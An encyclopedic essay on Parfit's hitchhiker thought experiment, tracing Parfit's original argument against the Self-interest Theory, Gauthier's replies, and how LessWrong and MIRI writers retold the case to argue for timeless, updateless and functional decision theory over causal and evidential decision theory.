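# Parfit's hitchhiker and its use in LessWrong decision theory

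## The case as Parfit wrote it and as LessWrong retells it

Parfit's hitchhiker is a thought experiment about promises and rational choice. A traveller stranded in a desert meets a driver who could take them home. The traveller has no money with them and can only promise to pay at the end of the ride, when paying will no longer benefit them. The driver can tell whether the traveller means it. A traveller who would not pay is therefore left in the desert, which is worse for them than paying.

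The British philosopher Derek Parfit published the case in 1984, in a chapter on self-interest. It later became a standard problem for comparing decision theories on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, and at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the research organisation of the forum's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. Writers in that circle also rewrote the case, and some of what is now attributed to Parfit is Yudkowsky's.

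### A night in the desert

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, tells the story in the first person. He is driving through a desert at midnight when his car breaks down. He stops the only other driver, a stranger, and promises a great reward for a ride home, which he cannot pay until they arrive. He is transparent, meaning unable to deceive others, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He also knows that he is never self-denying, Parfit's term for someone who never does what they believe will be worse for themselves. Paying once he is home would be worse for him, so he knows that he would break his promise. The stranger knows it too, so Parfit spends the night in the desert.

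Parfit mentions no further harm, such as thirst or danger. He does not specify the amount of the reward or describe the stranger's character.

Parfit tells the story as part of an argument about what he calls the Self-interest Theory, or S. S gives each person one supremely rational ultimate aim, that their own life go as well as possible for them. An old objection is that S defeats itself. Parfit calls a theory indirectly self-defeating for someone if, when they try to achieve the aims it sets, those aims are on the whole worse achieved. He is concerned with people who never do what would be worse for them but still lose out because of their disposition to act that way. He sets aside people who fail through incompetence, such as a thief who steals whenever it looks safe and often gets caught.

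Parfit's first example is Kate, a writer who cares so much about her books that she works herself into exhaustion and depression. If she cared less, she would avoid the collapses but find her work boring, which would be even worse for her. Her case supports the argument only if happiness determines how well a life goes. If a good life is instead one in which a person's desires are fulfilled, her overwork may be good for her because it improves her books. Parfit adds the desert case for readers who are not hedonists, since on any account of self-interest, a night stuck in the desert is a loss the traveller would have paid to avoid.

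Parfit considers the objection that the traveller could simply decide to keep the promise, since this decision would get him home. He rejects it because nobody can decide to do what they know they will not do. If the traveller really can make that decision, he must believe that he will not remain "never self-denying", and Parfit adds the assumption that he would believe this only if it were true. Either way, it would be better for him to be trustworthy. Parfit does not infer from this that handing over the reward would be a rational act.

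### The dying traveller

Twenty-five years after Parfit, Yudkowsky (2009) retells the case in *Timeless Decision Theory*, a LessWrong post. The post is about problems he could not yet solve, and he uses the hitchhiker as an example of one he could. In his version, the traveller is running out of water and close to death. Both the traveller and the driver are perfectly selfish and reason like ideal players in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice. The driver is also Paul Ekman, a psychologist famous for reading faces. He asks whether the traveller will pay him $100 from a cash machine in town. The traveller says yes, but Ekman sees that this is a lie and drives off.

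In *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?* (2010), the LessWrong contributor SilasBarta simplified the story further. The rescuer is Omega, a stock character on the forum, where it is a superbeing that predicts people perfectly. Omega saves the traveller only if it predicts that the traveller will pay one cent after recovering. The two never speak, so the traveller makes no promise.

In Yudkowsky's *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, a wiki entry last updated in August 2016, the driver is again Ekman and the price is $1,000. Ekman does not want the bother of a small claims court, so he asks whether the traveller can honestly say that they will pay. He can also ask follow-up questions, such as whether the traveller has really thought it through. Yudkowsky adds that the face-reading need not be perfect, because even if a driver is only fairly good at it, a modest change in the chance of survival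 can be worth more than $1,000. He likes that the driver, unlike Omega, acts for reasons anyone can understand.

The most formal version is in *Functional Decision Theory*, a MIRI paper by Yudkowsky and Soares (2017). An agent is dying in the desert, the driver detects lies with 99% accuracy, the price is again $1,000, and being left to die is equivalent to losing $1,000,000. The driver has no way to enforce payment. Parfit's story and the 2009 post both end in the desert, with the traveller left behind, but the question in the 2017 version is whether an agent who has already reached the city should go to the cash machine.

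### Two decision theories and Newcomb's problem

The retellings are instead aimed at two theories of rational choice. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value, which is the average value of the possible effects, weighted by their probabilities. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act that is the best news about how things will turn out. The two usually agree, since an act is usually good news because it has good effects.

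They lead to different choices in Newcomb's problem. Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophers in a 1969 essay, as Schmidtz and Wright (2008) recount in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*. One box is transparent and holds $1,000. A second, opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, a predictor who has been right 99% of the time has put the million in the opaque box if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only that box. She has since left, and nothing the agent does can change what is in the box.

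An EDT agent treats her own choice as evidence about the prediction. One-boxing then has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000, and two-boxing has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000, or $11,000, so she takes one box. A CDT agent takes into account that the box is already either full or empty. If *p* is the probability that it is full, one-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever *p* is, so she takes both boxes. The predictor has usually foreseen this and left the box empty, so she typically gets $1,000.

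EDT does worse in Parfit's hitchhiker than in Newcomb's problem. Once in the city, the traveller can see that the ride has taken place, so paying gives an EDT agent no new evidence of it. On Yudkowsky's analysis, CDT and EDT agents would both refuse to pay, and the driver, foreseeing this, leaves them to die. Yudkowsky and his colleagues developed their own theories partly to do better in this case. In timeless decision theory (TDT), an agent chooses as if determining the output of the computation it runs. In updateless decision theory (UDT), begun by Wei Dai, an agent follows the policy that looked best before it observed anything. In functional decision theory (FDT), an agent picks the best output of its decision function.

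| Version | Stakes | Who detects the lie | Theory under test | Lesson drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parfit, 1984 | A night in the desert against "a great reward" | Any listener, because the traveller blushes | Self-interest Theory | Being never self-denying can be worse for a person |
| Yudkowsky, 2009 | Death against $100 | Ekman, an expert on faces | CDT | An agent able to rewrite itself would give up CDT |
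| Yudkowsky, 2016 | Death against $1,000 | Ekman, with follow-up questions | CDT and EDT | CDT and EDT agents die; TDT and UDT agents live |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017 | Death, worth −$1,000,000, against $1,000 | A driver with 99% accuracy | CDT and EDT | FDT agents get more of what they want |

### A different target

The change of theory matters more than the change of stakes. S is a theory about what to aim at. Parfit's traveller always acts on the aim S gives him, yet by that aim he does worse than a trustworthy person would. CDT is a theory about how to evaluate acts, whatever the agent wants. A CDT agent who wanted nothing for herself and lived only to build a hospital would also keep the $1,000 once she reached the city, because the hospital needs the money and she has already had the ride. Ekman would therefore leave her in the desert, as he would an egoist.

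A CDT agent would pay if she minded breaking her word more than losing $1,000. Paying would then have the better effects. She would know this while still in the desert, so she could honestly promise to pay. A commenter under SilasBarta's post explains ordinary human behaviour this way, arguing that people dislike breaking promises and are bad at lying, so a hitchhiker can pay and a driver can trust them without any new decision theory.

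Yudkowsky concedes in a footnote that an honest reader would keep the promise, but he asks whether the same reader would survive as an ideal selfish agent. Yudkowsky and Soares settle the matter by using dollars to stand for subjective utility, which covers everything the agent cares about. The $1,000 is therefore her net loss from paying, after accounting for any pangs of conscience, so their problem excludes agents whose conscience outweighs the fare.

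The two targets overlap somewhat. Under S, the rational act in a risky choice is the one with the greatest expected benefit, and Parfit weights each benefit by the chance that the act will produce it. This method is causal, or close to it, so his traveller reasons much as a CDT agent with selfish aims would, and a critic of CDT can fairly borrow the story. But when Parfit discusses the desert, he asks what kind of person it is good to be and does not compare this method with a rival.

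### The name, and how the case travelled

The name is older than LessWrong. R. Eric Barnes uses the phrase "Parfit's hitchhiker example" in the abstract of the 1997 journal article *Constraint Games and the Orthodox Theory of Rationality*, and cites the page of *Reasons and Persons* on which the story appears. Another 1997 paper by Barnes compares the hitchhiker with Newcomb's problem.

Barnes also distinguishes "behaviour games", in which the payoff depends on a prediction of what the player will do, from "disposition games", in which it depends on a judgement about the player's present state of mind. The retellings blur this distinction. Newcomb's problem is his example of a behaviour game. He counts the hitchhiker as a disposition game, along with Gregory Kavka's 1983 toxin puzzle, in which a host pays the player for sincerely intending to drink a toxin, whether or not the player later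 drinks it. He notes that one kind easily turns into the other. The toxin puzzle, for example, would become a behaviour game if Kavka's host paid based on a prediction of whether the player would drink.

The driver changes as the case is retold. Parfit's stranger hears the traveller's promise to pay and doesn't believe it, whereas SilasBarta's Omega hears no promise and predicts whether the traveller will pay. Yudkowsky and Soares first describe a driver who detects lies, then describe her as someone who helps if and only if she predicts that the agent will pay. They treat these descriptions as equivalent by assuming that the agent is clever enough to know what she will do in the city, so she can honestly say yes if and only if she will pay. Without that assumption, a lie detector would help a traveller who sincerely intends to pay but later changes their mind, whereas a driver who predicted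 the change would not.

Parfit's text became little known on LessWrong. In 2013 a commenter who had searched for the case and at first found nothing independent of the forum asked whether Parfit had really written it or Yudkowsky had made it up. Others supplied the title of the book. The confusion was easy to fall into because LessWrong's wiki entry, *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, presents Yudkowsky's dying traveller as the case and does not cite *Reasons and Persons*. The entry's edit history, under the Alignment Forum's *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, has Yudkowsky's wording from the first version onwards.

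Yudkowsky and Soares credit Parfit in their 2017 paper, under the date 1986, but the problem they then describe is the one with the dying agent. They later write that "Parfit's desert is stacked high with the corpses" of agents who give in to temptation, though nobody dies in Parfit's own version. The slip has some bearing on their argument, because they suspect that the vivid image of dying in the desert, which came from the retelling, may explain why people favour paying the driver and yet take both boxes in a comparable version of Newcomb's problem.

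How the case reached LessWrong is less clear. One possible source is *Good and Real* (2006), by the computer scientist Gary Drescher, which Yudkowsky and others on the forum admired. Bayesian Investor's 2009 review describes an argument in the book that starts from one-boxing and ends in ethics. Drescher's 2009 talk on the same themes, *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, covers Newcomb's problem, a variant with two transparent boxes, and the prisoner's dilemma, but not the hitchhiker. SilasBarta quotes the book at length on Newcomb's problem and altruism, then adds the hitchhiker himself. Yudkowsky's 2009 post credits Drescher with a transparent-box problem but gives no source for the hitchhiker. The 2017 paper credits Drescher with the transparent boxes and Parfit with the hitchhiker. Drescher clearly influenced how the forum treats such cases, but none of these sources shows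 that the hitchhiker reached the forum through his book.

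## Why Parfit did not conclude that paying is rational

In the first chapter of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit examines and rejects several arguments similar to this one: the traveller would have slept at home if he had been trustworthy, and a trustworthy traveller pays, so paying is rational. His main opponent was the Canadian philosopher David Gauthier, who tried to derive morality from the theory of rational choice and whose view implies that the traveller should pay.

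### Why S does not fail in its own terms

Parfit calls the Self-interest Theory (S) "indirectly individually self-defeating" in the traveller's case. He uses "individually" because he applies the test to particular people during particular periods, and "indirectly" because the defeat comes from the traveller's disposition rather than his acts. In *Introduction to the Collection*, from a volume of essays on Parfit's book, Sauchelli contrasts this with a directly self-defeating theory, where someone who successfully follows the theory thereby does worse by its aims.

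Parfit argues that S does not condemn itself, because it does not require people to be never self-denying. S implies that this is the supremely rational disposition, but also that the traveller would be irrational to keep it if he could lose it, because keeping it is worse for him. Parfit reconciles these claims by separating formal aims from substantive ones. Every theory of rationality gives people the formal aim of being rational. The one substantive aim under S is that a person's life go well, and being rational is not, as such, part of that aim. Calling a disposition supremely rational therefore does not amount to recommending it. Under S, the traveller, who cannot simply decide to keep his promise, should become trustworthy if he can.

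If he could have changed and did not, he spends the night in the desert because he failed to do what S required. Parfit compares him to a patient who dies after refusing a doctor's advice to move to a healthier climate, which is no criticism of the doctor. But he may be unable to change while he believes S, because he cannot bring himself to do what he thinks is irrational. Under S, he should then try to believe some other theory. If the same were true of everyone, S would be what Parfit calls self-effacing, but it could still be true. Parfit sees no reason to assume that the true theory of rationality is one people would do well to believe, though they may hope it is.

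### Acting on a motive that it was rational to acquire

According to S, then, it is rational for the traveller to make himself trustworthy but irrational for him to pay. Many readers will find that combination suspect. Their suspicion rests on a principle Parfit labels (G1): if it would be rational for someone to cause himself to have a motive, and irrational for him to cause himself to lose it, then it cannot be irrational for him to act on it.

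Parfit's counterexample is Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery, named after Thomas Schelling. The victim gets his idea from Schelling's book *The Strategy of Conflict*. A robber breaks into a house and orders the owner to open a safe full of gold. Unless he gets the gold within five minutes, he will start shooting the owner's children one by one. The police are at least fifteen minutes away. If the owner gives in, the robber may kill the whole family so that they can't describe his car, but if the owner refuses, the robber may kill one child to show that he is serious.

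The owner drinks a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time. He staggers around the room and tells the robber to kill the children, because he loves them. When the robber tortures him, he asks for more. Threats can no longer get the safe open, so the robber's only option is to flee. The robber also has less reason to kill the owner, who is too irrational to note down a number plate.

On any plausible theory, the owner was rational to take the drug, and he would be irrational to sober up while the robber is still there. Both conditions in (G1) hold, but what he does under the drug is crazy. Parfit concludes that (G1) is false and calls this a case of rational irrationality.

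Parfit gives a similar example from ordinary life. Kate is a writer whose desire to work drives her to overwork, but it would be irrational for her to lose that desire, because it makes her happier on the whole. She can therefore admit that the overwork is irrational and still deny that she herself is irrational. A believer in S who had made himself trustworthy could think of paying the driver in the same way.

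One might object to S that no theory can demand the impossible, and Kate cannot both have the motives that are best for her and always act rationally. Parfit answers that the owner of the safe cannot avoid acting irrationally either, since he does so if he refuses the drug and also once he has taken it. Any plausible theory has this result in the robbery, so it is not a special fault in S.

### The bomb and the coconut

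The owner of the safe is out of his mind, whereas a trustworthy traveller pays deliberately and may believe that he has good reason to. Parfit therefore turns to an argument about beliefs, in which he imagines that everyone is transparent, perhaps because lie detectors have become cheap and accurate. Some agreements benefit everyone who joins them, even though each person would gain by breaking their own promise. Nobody would let a person known to be never self-denying join such an agreement, so under S everyone would have reason to become trustworthy.

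Suppose also that people could become trustworthy only by coming to believe that it is rational to keep a promise even when doing so is worse for them. Under S, it would then be rational for them to acquire this belief, perhaps from a hypnotist, who would also have to make them forget the treatment. Some people conclude that the belief must be correct. If they were right, they would have solved what the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called "the profoundest problem of Ethics", by showing that moral reasons can outweigh self-interested ones.

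Parfit's short reply is that if S is true, the new belief is false, because it contradicts S. If S is false, the fact that S recommends the belief does not support it, just as a false theory that recommended believing in a flat Earth would be no evidence about the Earth's shape. Some people he knew were not convinced, so he also attacks a principle that their argument seems to need. This principle, which he labels (G2), is that an act is rational whenever it is rational to make oneself believe that it is.

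Two transparent people who are never self-denying share a desert island. One of them turns himself into a threat-fulfiller, who always carries out his threats, even when doing so is worse for him. He has a bomb that could destroy the island, and by threatening to explode it he makes the other man his slave. The slave cannot escape by killing his master, because the bomb goes off unless the master regularly dials a secret number. But he can escape by becoming a threat-ignorer, who always ignores threats, even when doing so is worse for him. If his master sees the change, threatening him becomes pointless. Parfit assumes that the slave can change in this way only by making himself believe that it is always rational to ignore threats. The master might threaten him anyway, but near-certain freedom is worth that small risk, so under S it is rational for the slave to acquire the belief.

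Then the master forgets for a moment that the other man has become a threat-ignorer, and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut that the threat-ignorer has just picked. The threat-ignorer knows that the master will do it, but he acts on his new belief and refuses, and both men die. By (G2) his refusal was rational. Parfit thinks it plainly was not, since it was disastrous for him and "better for no one". He grants only that the man was not irrational, because it had been rational for him to acquire the belief.

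The example refutes (G2), but it does not settle whether paying the driver is rational. Refusing the coconut helps nobody, whereas paying helps the driver, who has already done her part. The traveller may therefore have a reason to pay that does not apply on the island.

### Gauthier's case for keeping the bargain

Gauthier (1983) argues in *The Incompleat Egoist* that egoism serves a person well when their surroundings do not respond to their choices, but fails when other people base their own choices on what they expect that person to do. The driver in the desert does this by deciding whether to help according to whether the hitchhiker seems likely to pay.

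*Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) develops the point in a case adapted from David Hume, with the same structure as the hitchhiker. A farmer's crops ripen a week before his neighbour's, and both would do better by harvesting together. The neighbour will help first only if she expects help in return, and she can tell whether an assurance is sincere. But the farmer is about to retire to Florida, does not care about her, and has no reputation to protect. Once his crops are in, helping her would take effort and bring him no benefit. He knows this, so he cannot sincerely promise to help, and he harvests alone.

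Gauthier rejects the reply that this is the best a rational person can do in the circumstances. Unlike being a bad liar, being rational does not limit what the farmer can do, since a rational person is able to help and would help if he had sufficient reason. If the farmer's reasons come from the aim that his life go well, it is troubling that acting successfully on them predictably makes his life go worse.

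Gauthier then imagines an objector, who he says "might be Derek Parfit". The objector thinks it is rational for the farmer to acquire a false belief about what is rational. On this view, an act can come from a useful way of thinking and still be irrational, just as a belief can be useful and still be false. Gauthier rejects the parallel because he thinks individual acts have no standard comparable to truth. He thinks we should instead assess ways of deliberating by how well a person's life goes when they use them, including the opportunities they open up. A farmer who is prepared to honour an assurance even when doing so leaves him worse off can give sincere assurances, and so he gets his crops in with his neighbour's help. Gauthier concludes that the farmer's way of deliberating is rational, and that helping her in return, which it leads him to do, is therefore rational too. He grants that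 the objector's position is consistent, but sees no reason to accept an account of deliberation that defeats its own purpose when another is available.

He thinks it is rational to honour an assurance if doing so leaves a person better off than if they had given none. He does not think every promise binds. Someone who foolishly promises to meet a friend come what may, forgetting an important interview, may break the promise. But someone who offers $100 for an object the owner would have sold for $50 must still pay the $100, provided the object is worth that much to him. By this test the hitchhiker should pay, since he is far better off rescued and paying the fare than left behind.

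Gauthier gives the same verdict on Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which a donor pays a million dollars at midnight for the intention to drink a toxin at eight the next morning that causes a day's illness. He answers the objection that it is mad to drink once the money is in the bank by pointing out that most people would agree to spend the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in their mouth set to deliver the toxin at eight, if nothing else would convince the donor. Deciding to drink is an easier way to get the same million, so he thinks it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin".

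Gauthier had already taken the view further in 1989, in a paper on Newcomb's problem. In the transparent version, the agent can see $1,000,000 in one box and $1,000 in the other, and nothing prevents her from taking both. According to *Constraint Games and the Orthodox Theory of Rationality*, Gauthier held that it is rational to leave the $1,000. He thus reached the LessWrong verdict on such cases twenty years before Yudkowsky's post, although he did so by thinking about intentions and dispositions and had no theory of agents as computations.

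### Three versions of Gauthier's principle

Parfit, in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, which he completed in 1994 and published in 2001, argues that no wording of Gauthier's view gives the right answer about both promises and threats. He starts with a principle he finds in Gauthier's early work:

- **(A)** It is rational to act on a disposition if one acquired it because one reasonably believed that doing so would make one's life go better.

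This makes it rational for the traveller to pay, but it also makes it rational to refuse the coconut and die. Gauthier at first accepted that result, writing in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), "We are unmoved." He later decided that nobody need stand by a disposition that has plainly failed them, which led him to a second wording:

- **(B)** It is rational to act on a disposition if one has reason to believe that, in acquiring it, one made one's life go better.

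The traveller should still pay, since being trustworthy got him home. The threat-ignorer no longer has to die, because he can see that his disposition has turned out badly. Parfit then changes the story. Suppose that the man would have died some time ago if he had not become a threat-ignorer. Acquiring the disposition did make his life go better, so (B) again makes it rational to refuse the coconut. In case anyone thinks death no worse than slavery, Parfit adds a rescue party that has just landed on the beach, so that the man will soon be free if he gives in. Parfit cannot see why a past benefit should make it rational to die now. He suggests that Gauthier could retreat once more:

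- **(C)** It is rational to act on a disposition if one has reason to believe that, in having it now, one is making one's life go better.

This deals with the coconut, but it also removes the reason to keep the promise. Being trustworthy helps a person while they are negotiating. Once the other side has done its part, a person who could break the promise quickly and in secret would be better off without that disposition for the time it takes to break it. A traveller who is already home and has no further bargains to make therefore has no reason under (C) to pay.

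MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, discusses a similar objection by Mark Vorobej about nuclear deterrence, that a disposition to retaliate is the best one to have before an attack but not after one. MacIntosh agrees that Gauthier's argument fails on its own terms, but he thinks it can be rational to retaliate because it can be rational to change one's preferences. A traveller who changed his preferences in this way would care more about keeping his word than about the money, so he would most want to pay. This would get him home, but it does not solve Yudkowsky and Soares's problem, where the fare is a net loss even after such feelings are counted.

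Barnes defends the orthodox theory more aggressively in *Constraint Games and the Orthodox Theory of Rationality*, arguing that its followers do significantly better than followers of Gauthier's theory in cases like the hitchhiker. In his view, they can get the disposition they need by cultivating a weakness of will, and they sometimes get to keep the money, which Gauthier's agents never do.

Gauthier argued in response that the crazy acts in the robbery are rational on any view, because they convince the robber. Parfit replied with a case in which the robber sees the owner take the drug and knows what it does. When the owner then beats his children because he loves them, the beating achieves nothing, but on Gauthier's view it is still rational because it comes from a disposition that benefits him. Gauthier also conceded that a demon might reward people for holding false beliefs about rationality.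 Parfit took this to show that the benefit of believing an act is rational does not make it rational.

Parfit and Gauthier also disagreed about deterrence. Gauthier held that anyone who accepts a policy cannot consistently reject the acts it requires. Parfit answered that a deterrent policy requires only the intention to retaliate, and that the acts a useful disposition leads to can be unwelcome side effects. This answer fits Parfit's desert story, where the stranger reads the traveller's face. It fits less well if the driver predicts whether the traveller will pay, because then only a traveller who will actually pay can count on a ride.

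By 1994 Gauthier had given up part of his position, the claim that if it is rational to make a threat, it is rational to carry it out. In *Assure and Threaten* he accepts that carrying out a failed threat is irrational because it normally leaves a person worse off than if they had never made it. Unlike most threats, the traveller's promise passes this test, which is a better result than (A) gives.

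However, the new test can rule out a promise that looks worthwhile. Suppose that the farmer values harvesting alone at 5. If he and his neighbour help each other, he has a 0.8 chance of ending up with 8 and a 0.2 chance of ending up with 0, for an expected value of 6.4. But if he is unlucky, keeping a promise to help will leave him worse off than if he had made none, so he can sincerely promise only to help if he is lucky. That offer is worth 8 to his neighbour, who turns it down because she can get 9 by working alone.

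Gauthier tries to defend some of these bargains by assessing whole policies. He argues that a firm may rationally retaliate against a price cut, even at a loss, if it is better off than it would have been without a policy of retaliating. He excludes "apocalyptic" threats, where retaliating would lose more than the whole policy had gained. This limit does not seem to exclude Parfit's revised coconut story, since a man whose policy once saved his life is better off for having had it, even if following it kills him today.

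### What Parfit leaves open

None of this commits Parfit to saying that the traveller should keep the money. He writes that there "may be other grounds" for thinking it rational to keep a promise even when doing so is worse for oneself. He denies only that the benefits of being trustworthy, or of believing that promise-keeping is rational, are such grounds. Anyone who cites him in support of the argument for paying therefore credits him with an inference he rejected.

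Parfit did not endorse breaking the promise either. Paying is irrational according to S, but he thought S was false. Sauchelli describes three arguments against S from the second part of the book. First, it may be rational to care about some things, such as moral duty or a great work of art, at least as much as about one's own well-being. Second, S gives special weight to one person, the agent, but not to any one time, and Parfit thinks a theory should treat persons and times alike. Third, it may not be irrational to care more about some parts of one's life than others, such as the future more than the past. Parfit later adds an argument from the nature of personal identity. None of these arguments relies on the desert case, and a person could accept them all without knowing whether the traveller should pay.

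## How updateless and functional decision theory conclude that one should pay

The decision theorists around MIRI agree with Gauthier that one should pay, and Yudkowsky and Soares list his 1994 paper among the forerunners of their own theory. Unlike Gauthier, they reach this conclusion by changing the calculation an agent makes when she compares paying with keeping the money.

### Why CDT and EDT agents refuse

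In the 2017 version, a CDT agent who has reached town values paying at −$1,000 and refusing at $0, because nothing she does at the cash machine can put her back in the desert. An EDT agent makes the same comparison because she can already see the city, so both refuse.

In the desert, both agents would sign an enforceable contract to pay. Without one, they know they will refuse to pay, and the driver sees through their promise 99 times in 100. A CDT agent who could rewrite her own motives before the driver looked at her would do so, because this would cause the driver to take her, but the problem does not include that option.

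### Calculators and chewing gum

The theories that recommend paying rely on what Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence, a relation between two things whose behaviour follows from the same computation. Their example is two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither affects the other, but anyone who sees 7336 on one can be fairly sure what the other shows. It would be odd to imagine one giving a different sum while the other stayed the same. Similarly, a driver who accurately predicts the traveller has a good model of the traveller's reasoning. If the traveller imagines that reasoning ending in "keep the money", she should also imagine the driver foreseeing it.

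A correlation between a choice and an outcome is not enough to sway a TDT agent. Yudkowsky's 2010 paper *Timeless Decision Theory* describes a gene that makes people prone both to fatal throat abscesses and to chewing gum. Among people with the gene, 89% of chewers die of abscesses, against 99% of those who abstain. Among people without it, the figures are 8% and 11%. Chewing gum therefore lowers the risk for both groups, although chewers overall die far more often because most of them have the gene. The gene does not model anyone's reasoning, so a TDT agent chews. Yudkowsky contrasts this with Newcomb's problem, where a CDT agent would bind herself to take one box if she could do so before the prediction was made, but she would have no reason to bind herself to give up gum.

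A TDT agent in town reasons that if her computation's output were "refuse", the driver would have foreseen it and left her to die, so she pays.

For a UDT agent, paying on arrival was the better policy before she observed anything, and reaching the city gives her no reason to reconsider. The same reasoning applies to a more extreme puzzle, for which Yudkowsky had no general theory in 2009. Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $1,000. On tails, it gives her $1,000,000, but only if it predicted that she would have paid on heads. The coin lands heads, so paying can no longer win her anything. A UDT agent still pays, because before the toss the policy of paying on heads had an expected value of 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000, or $499,500.

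### The formula for FDT

Yudkowsky and Soares write FDT's rule as:

FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = argmax over *a* of E(*V* | do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*))

| Symbol | Meaning | In the hitchhiker |
|---|---|---|
| *x* | What the agent has observed | She is in the city |
| *a* | An available action | Pay, or refuse |
| *P* | Her probabilities, including those for the outputs of functions | The driver is right 99% of the time |
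| *G* | A graph of what depends on what, through causation or logic | Her act and the driver's prediction both depend on her decision function |
| *V* | The value of the outcome | $0, −$1,000 or −$1,000,000 |
| E | The expected value | An average over the driver being right or wrong |
| do | Sets one variable and recalculates only what depends on it | Suppose that her function's output is "refuse" |
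| argmax | Picks the action with the highest expected value | Pay |

FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) appears twice. On the left, it is the action the agent takes. Inside the brackets, it is a variable in her model of the world that stands for the result of her own reasoning.

The corresponding expression for CDT is E(*V* | do(ACT = *a*), OBS = *x*), where ACT is the agent's physical act and OBS is her observation. The driver's prediction came before the act and does not causally depend on it, so a CDT agent holds the prediction fixed when she imagines acting differently. She also holds her arrival in the city fixed. An FDT agent uses the observation only to select which variable to set, namely her output on seeing the city. When she supposes that this output is "refuse", she imagines a world in which she probably never reached the city.

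### What paying is worth

Yudkowsky and Soares do not work through the arithmetic for the hitchhiker, but it is short if the driver is equally accurate about payers and refusers:

- Paying: 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990
- Refusing: 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000

More generally, let *p* be the driver's accuracy, *L* the loss from being left behind and *c* the fare. Paying is worth −*pc* − (1 − *p*)*L* and refusing is worth −*pL*, so paying is better when *p* > *L*/(2*L* − *c*). With the 2017 numbers, the driver needs to be right only about 50.03% of the time. If the fare were $500,000, the driver would have to be right two times in three.

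The threshold is so low that the case doesn't need an expert on faces. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, similarly argues that a predictor good enough for EDT to favour one box in Newcomb's problem is feasible without anything fantastic. Neal still thinks taking both boxes is rational in such cases, so making the predictor realistic does not end the disagreement.

All sides, including Parfit and followers of CDT, could agree that the two totals give the value of being a payer and of being a refuser, and that payers do $979,010 better on average. The dispute is about whether the totals also give the value of paying or refusing once in town, where a CDT agent still compares −$1,000 with $0.

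### The same problem with transparent boxes

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the transparent Newcomb problem, the predictor put $1,000,000 in the first box if and only if she predicted that the agent would leave the $1,000 in the second box behind on seeing both boxes full. They call taking one box here "precisely equivalent" to paying the driver.

An agent who would leave the $1,000 when the other box is full has an expected payoff of 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000, or $990,010, since she takes the $1,000 if the predictor has wrongly left the other box empty. An agent who would take both boxes has an expected payoff of 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000. Each total is $1,001,000 more than the corresponding total for the hitchhiker, and adding the same amount to every outcome does not change which choice is best.

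People nevertheless judge the two cases differently. Yudkowsky and Soares report that most people would take both full boxes, while many think the traveller should pay. They suggest that this is partly because the desert is vivid and partly because the hitchhiker case has "moral overtones", since a traveller who keeps the money betrays someone who saved her life. If people think she should pay because of the betrayal, their judgement is a moral one and gives little support to a theory about getting what one wants. The betrayal cannot be counted as a further loss to the traveller either, because the $1,000 already allows for her conscience.

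Someone confident about taking both boxes could also use the equivalence to infer that the hitchhiker need not pay. Yudkowsky and Soares give little weight to intuitions that vary so much with the framing. They rely instead on three arguments about the boxes, which also apply to the hitchhiker.

### Precommitment, information and utility

CDT and EDT agents would both bind themselves to take one box in the transparent Newcomb problem if they knew about it in advance. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as if one had done so. Binding oneself takes foresight and can cost money, whereas an FDT agent simply acts as she would have bound herself to act. Parfit's armed robbery case counts against this step, since the owner of the safe was rational to take the drug but acted irrationally under its influence.

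The argument from the value of information starts from the principle that a rational agent should never expect to be worse off for learning something. An EDT agent facing the transparent boxes would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing what they contain. In the desert, she would also do better to decide whether to pay the driver before learning whether he had picked her up. Paying would then be evidence that he had, so she would pay, and the driver would probably take her. This counts against EDT but not against CDT, since a CDT agent would refuse to pay whether or not she knew she had been picked up.

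Yudkowsky and Soares think the argument from utility gives the other two arguments their force. FDT agents almost always find the box full, while CDT and EDT agents almost always find it empty. They write that anyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT, and that it would be strange to have to hide textbooks from her in case she adopted the "correct" theory and did worse. Parfit had already accepted something close to this strange outcome, since he thought people might do better not to believe the true theory of rationality. The argument will therefore mainly persuade those who already judge theories of rational choice by how well their followers do.

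### Agents that can rewrite themselves

Yudkowsky cared about this in 2009 because he was thinking about artificial intelligence that could modify itself. An AI using CDT that expected to meet drivers like Ekman would soon rewrite itself to stop losing in this way, so he saw little point in studying CDT as a theory for such a machine. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) also argues that neither standard theory describes an ideal procedure for artificial systems to approximate.

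The rewritten agent would not be an FDT agent, however. Yudkowsky and Soares note that under CDT an agent should change how she handles future dilemmas but keep using CDT in those already under way. If she rewrote herself in the morning, she would pay a driver who judged her in the afternoon, but not one who had judged her the day before. Some causal decision theorists, including James Joyce, accept this inconsistency over time as rational. Yudkowsky and Soares object that a theory is a poor candidate for the correct one if, by its own standard, its followers should abandon it as soon as possible. The argument shows that a CDT agent has reason to become a payer, but Parfit would have agreed.

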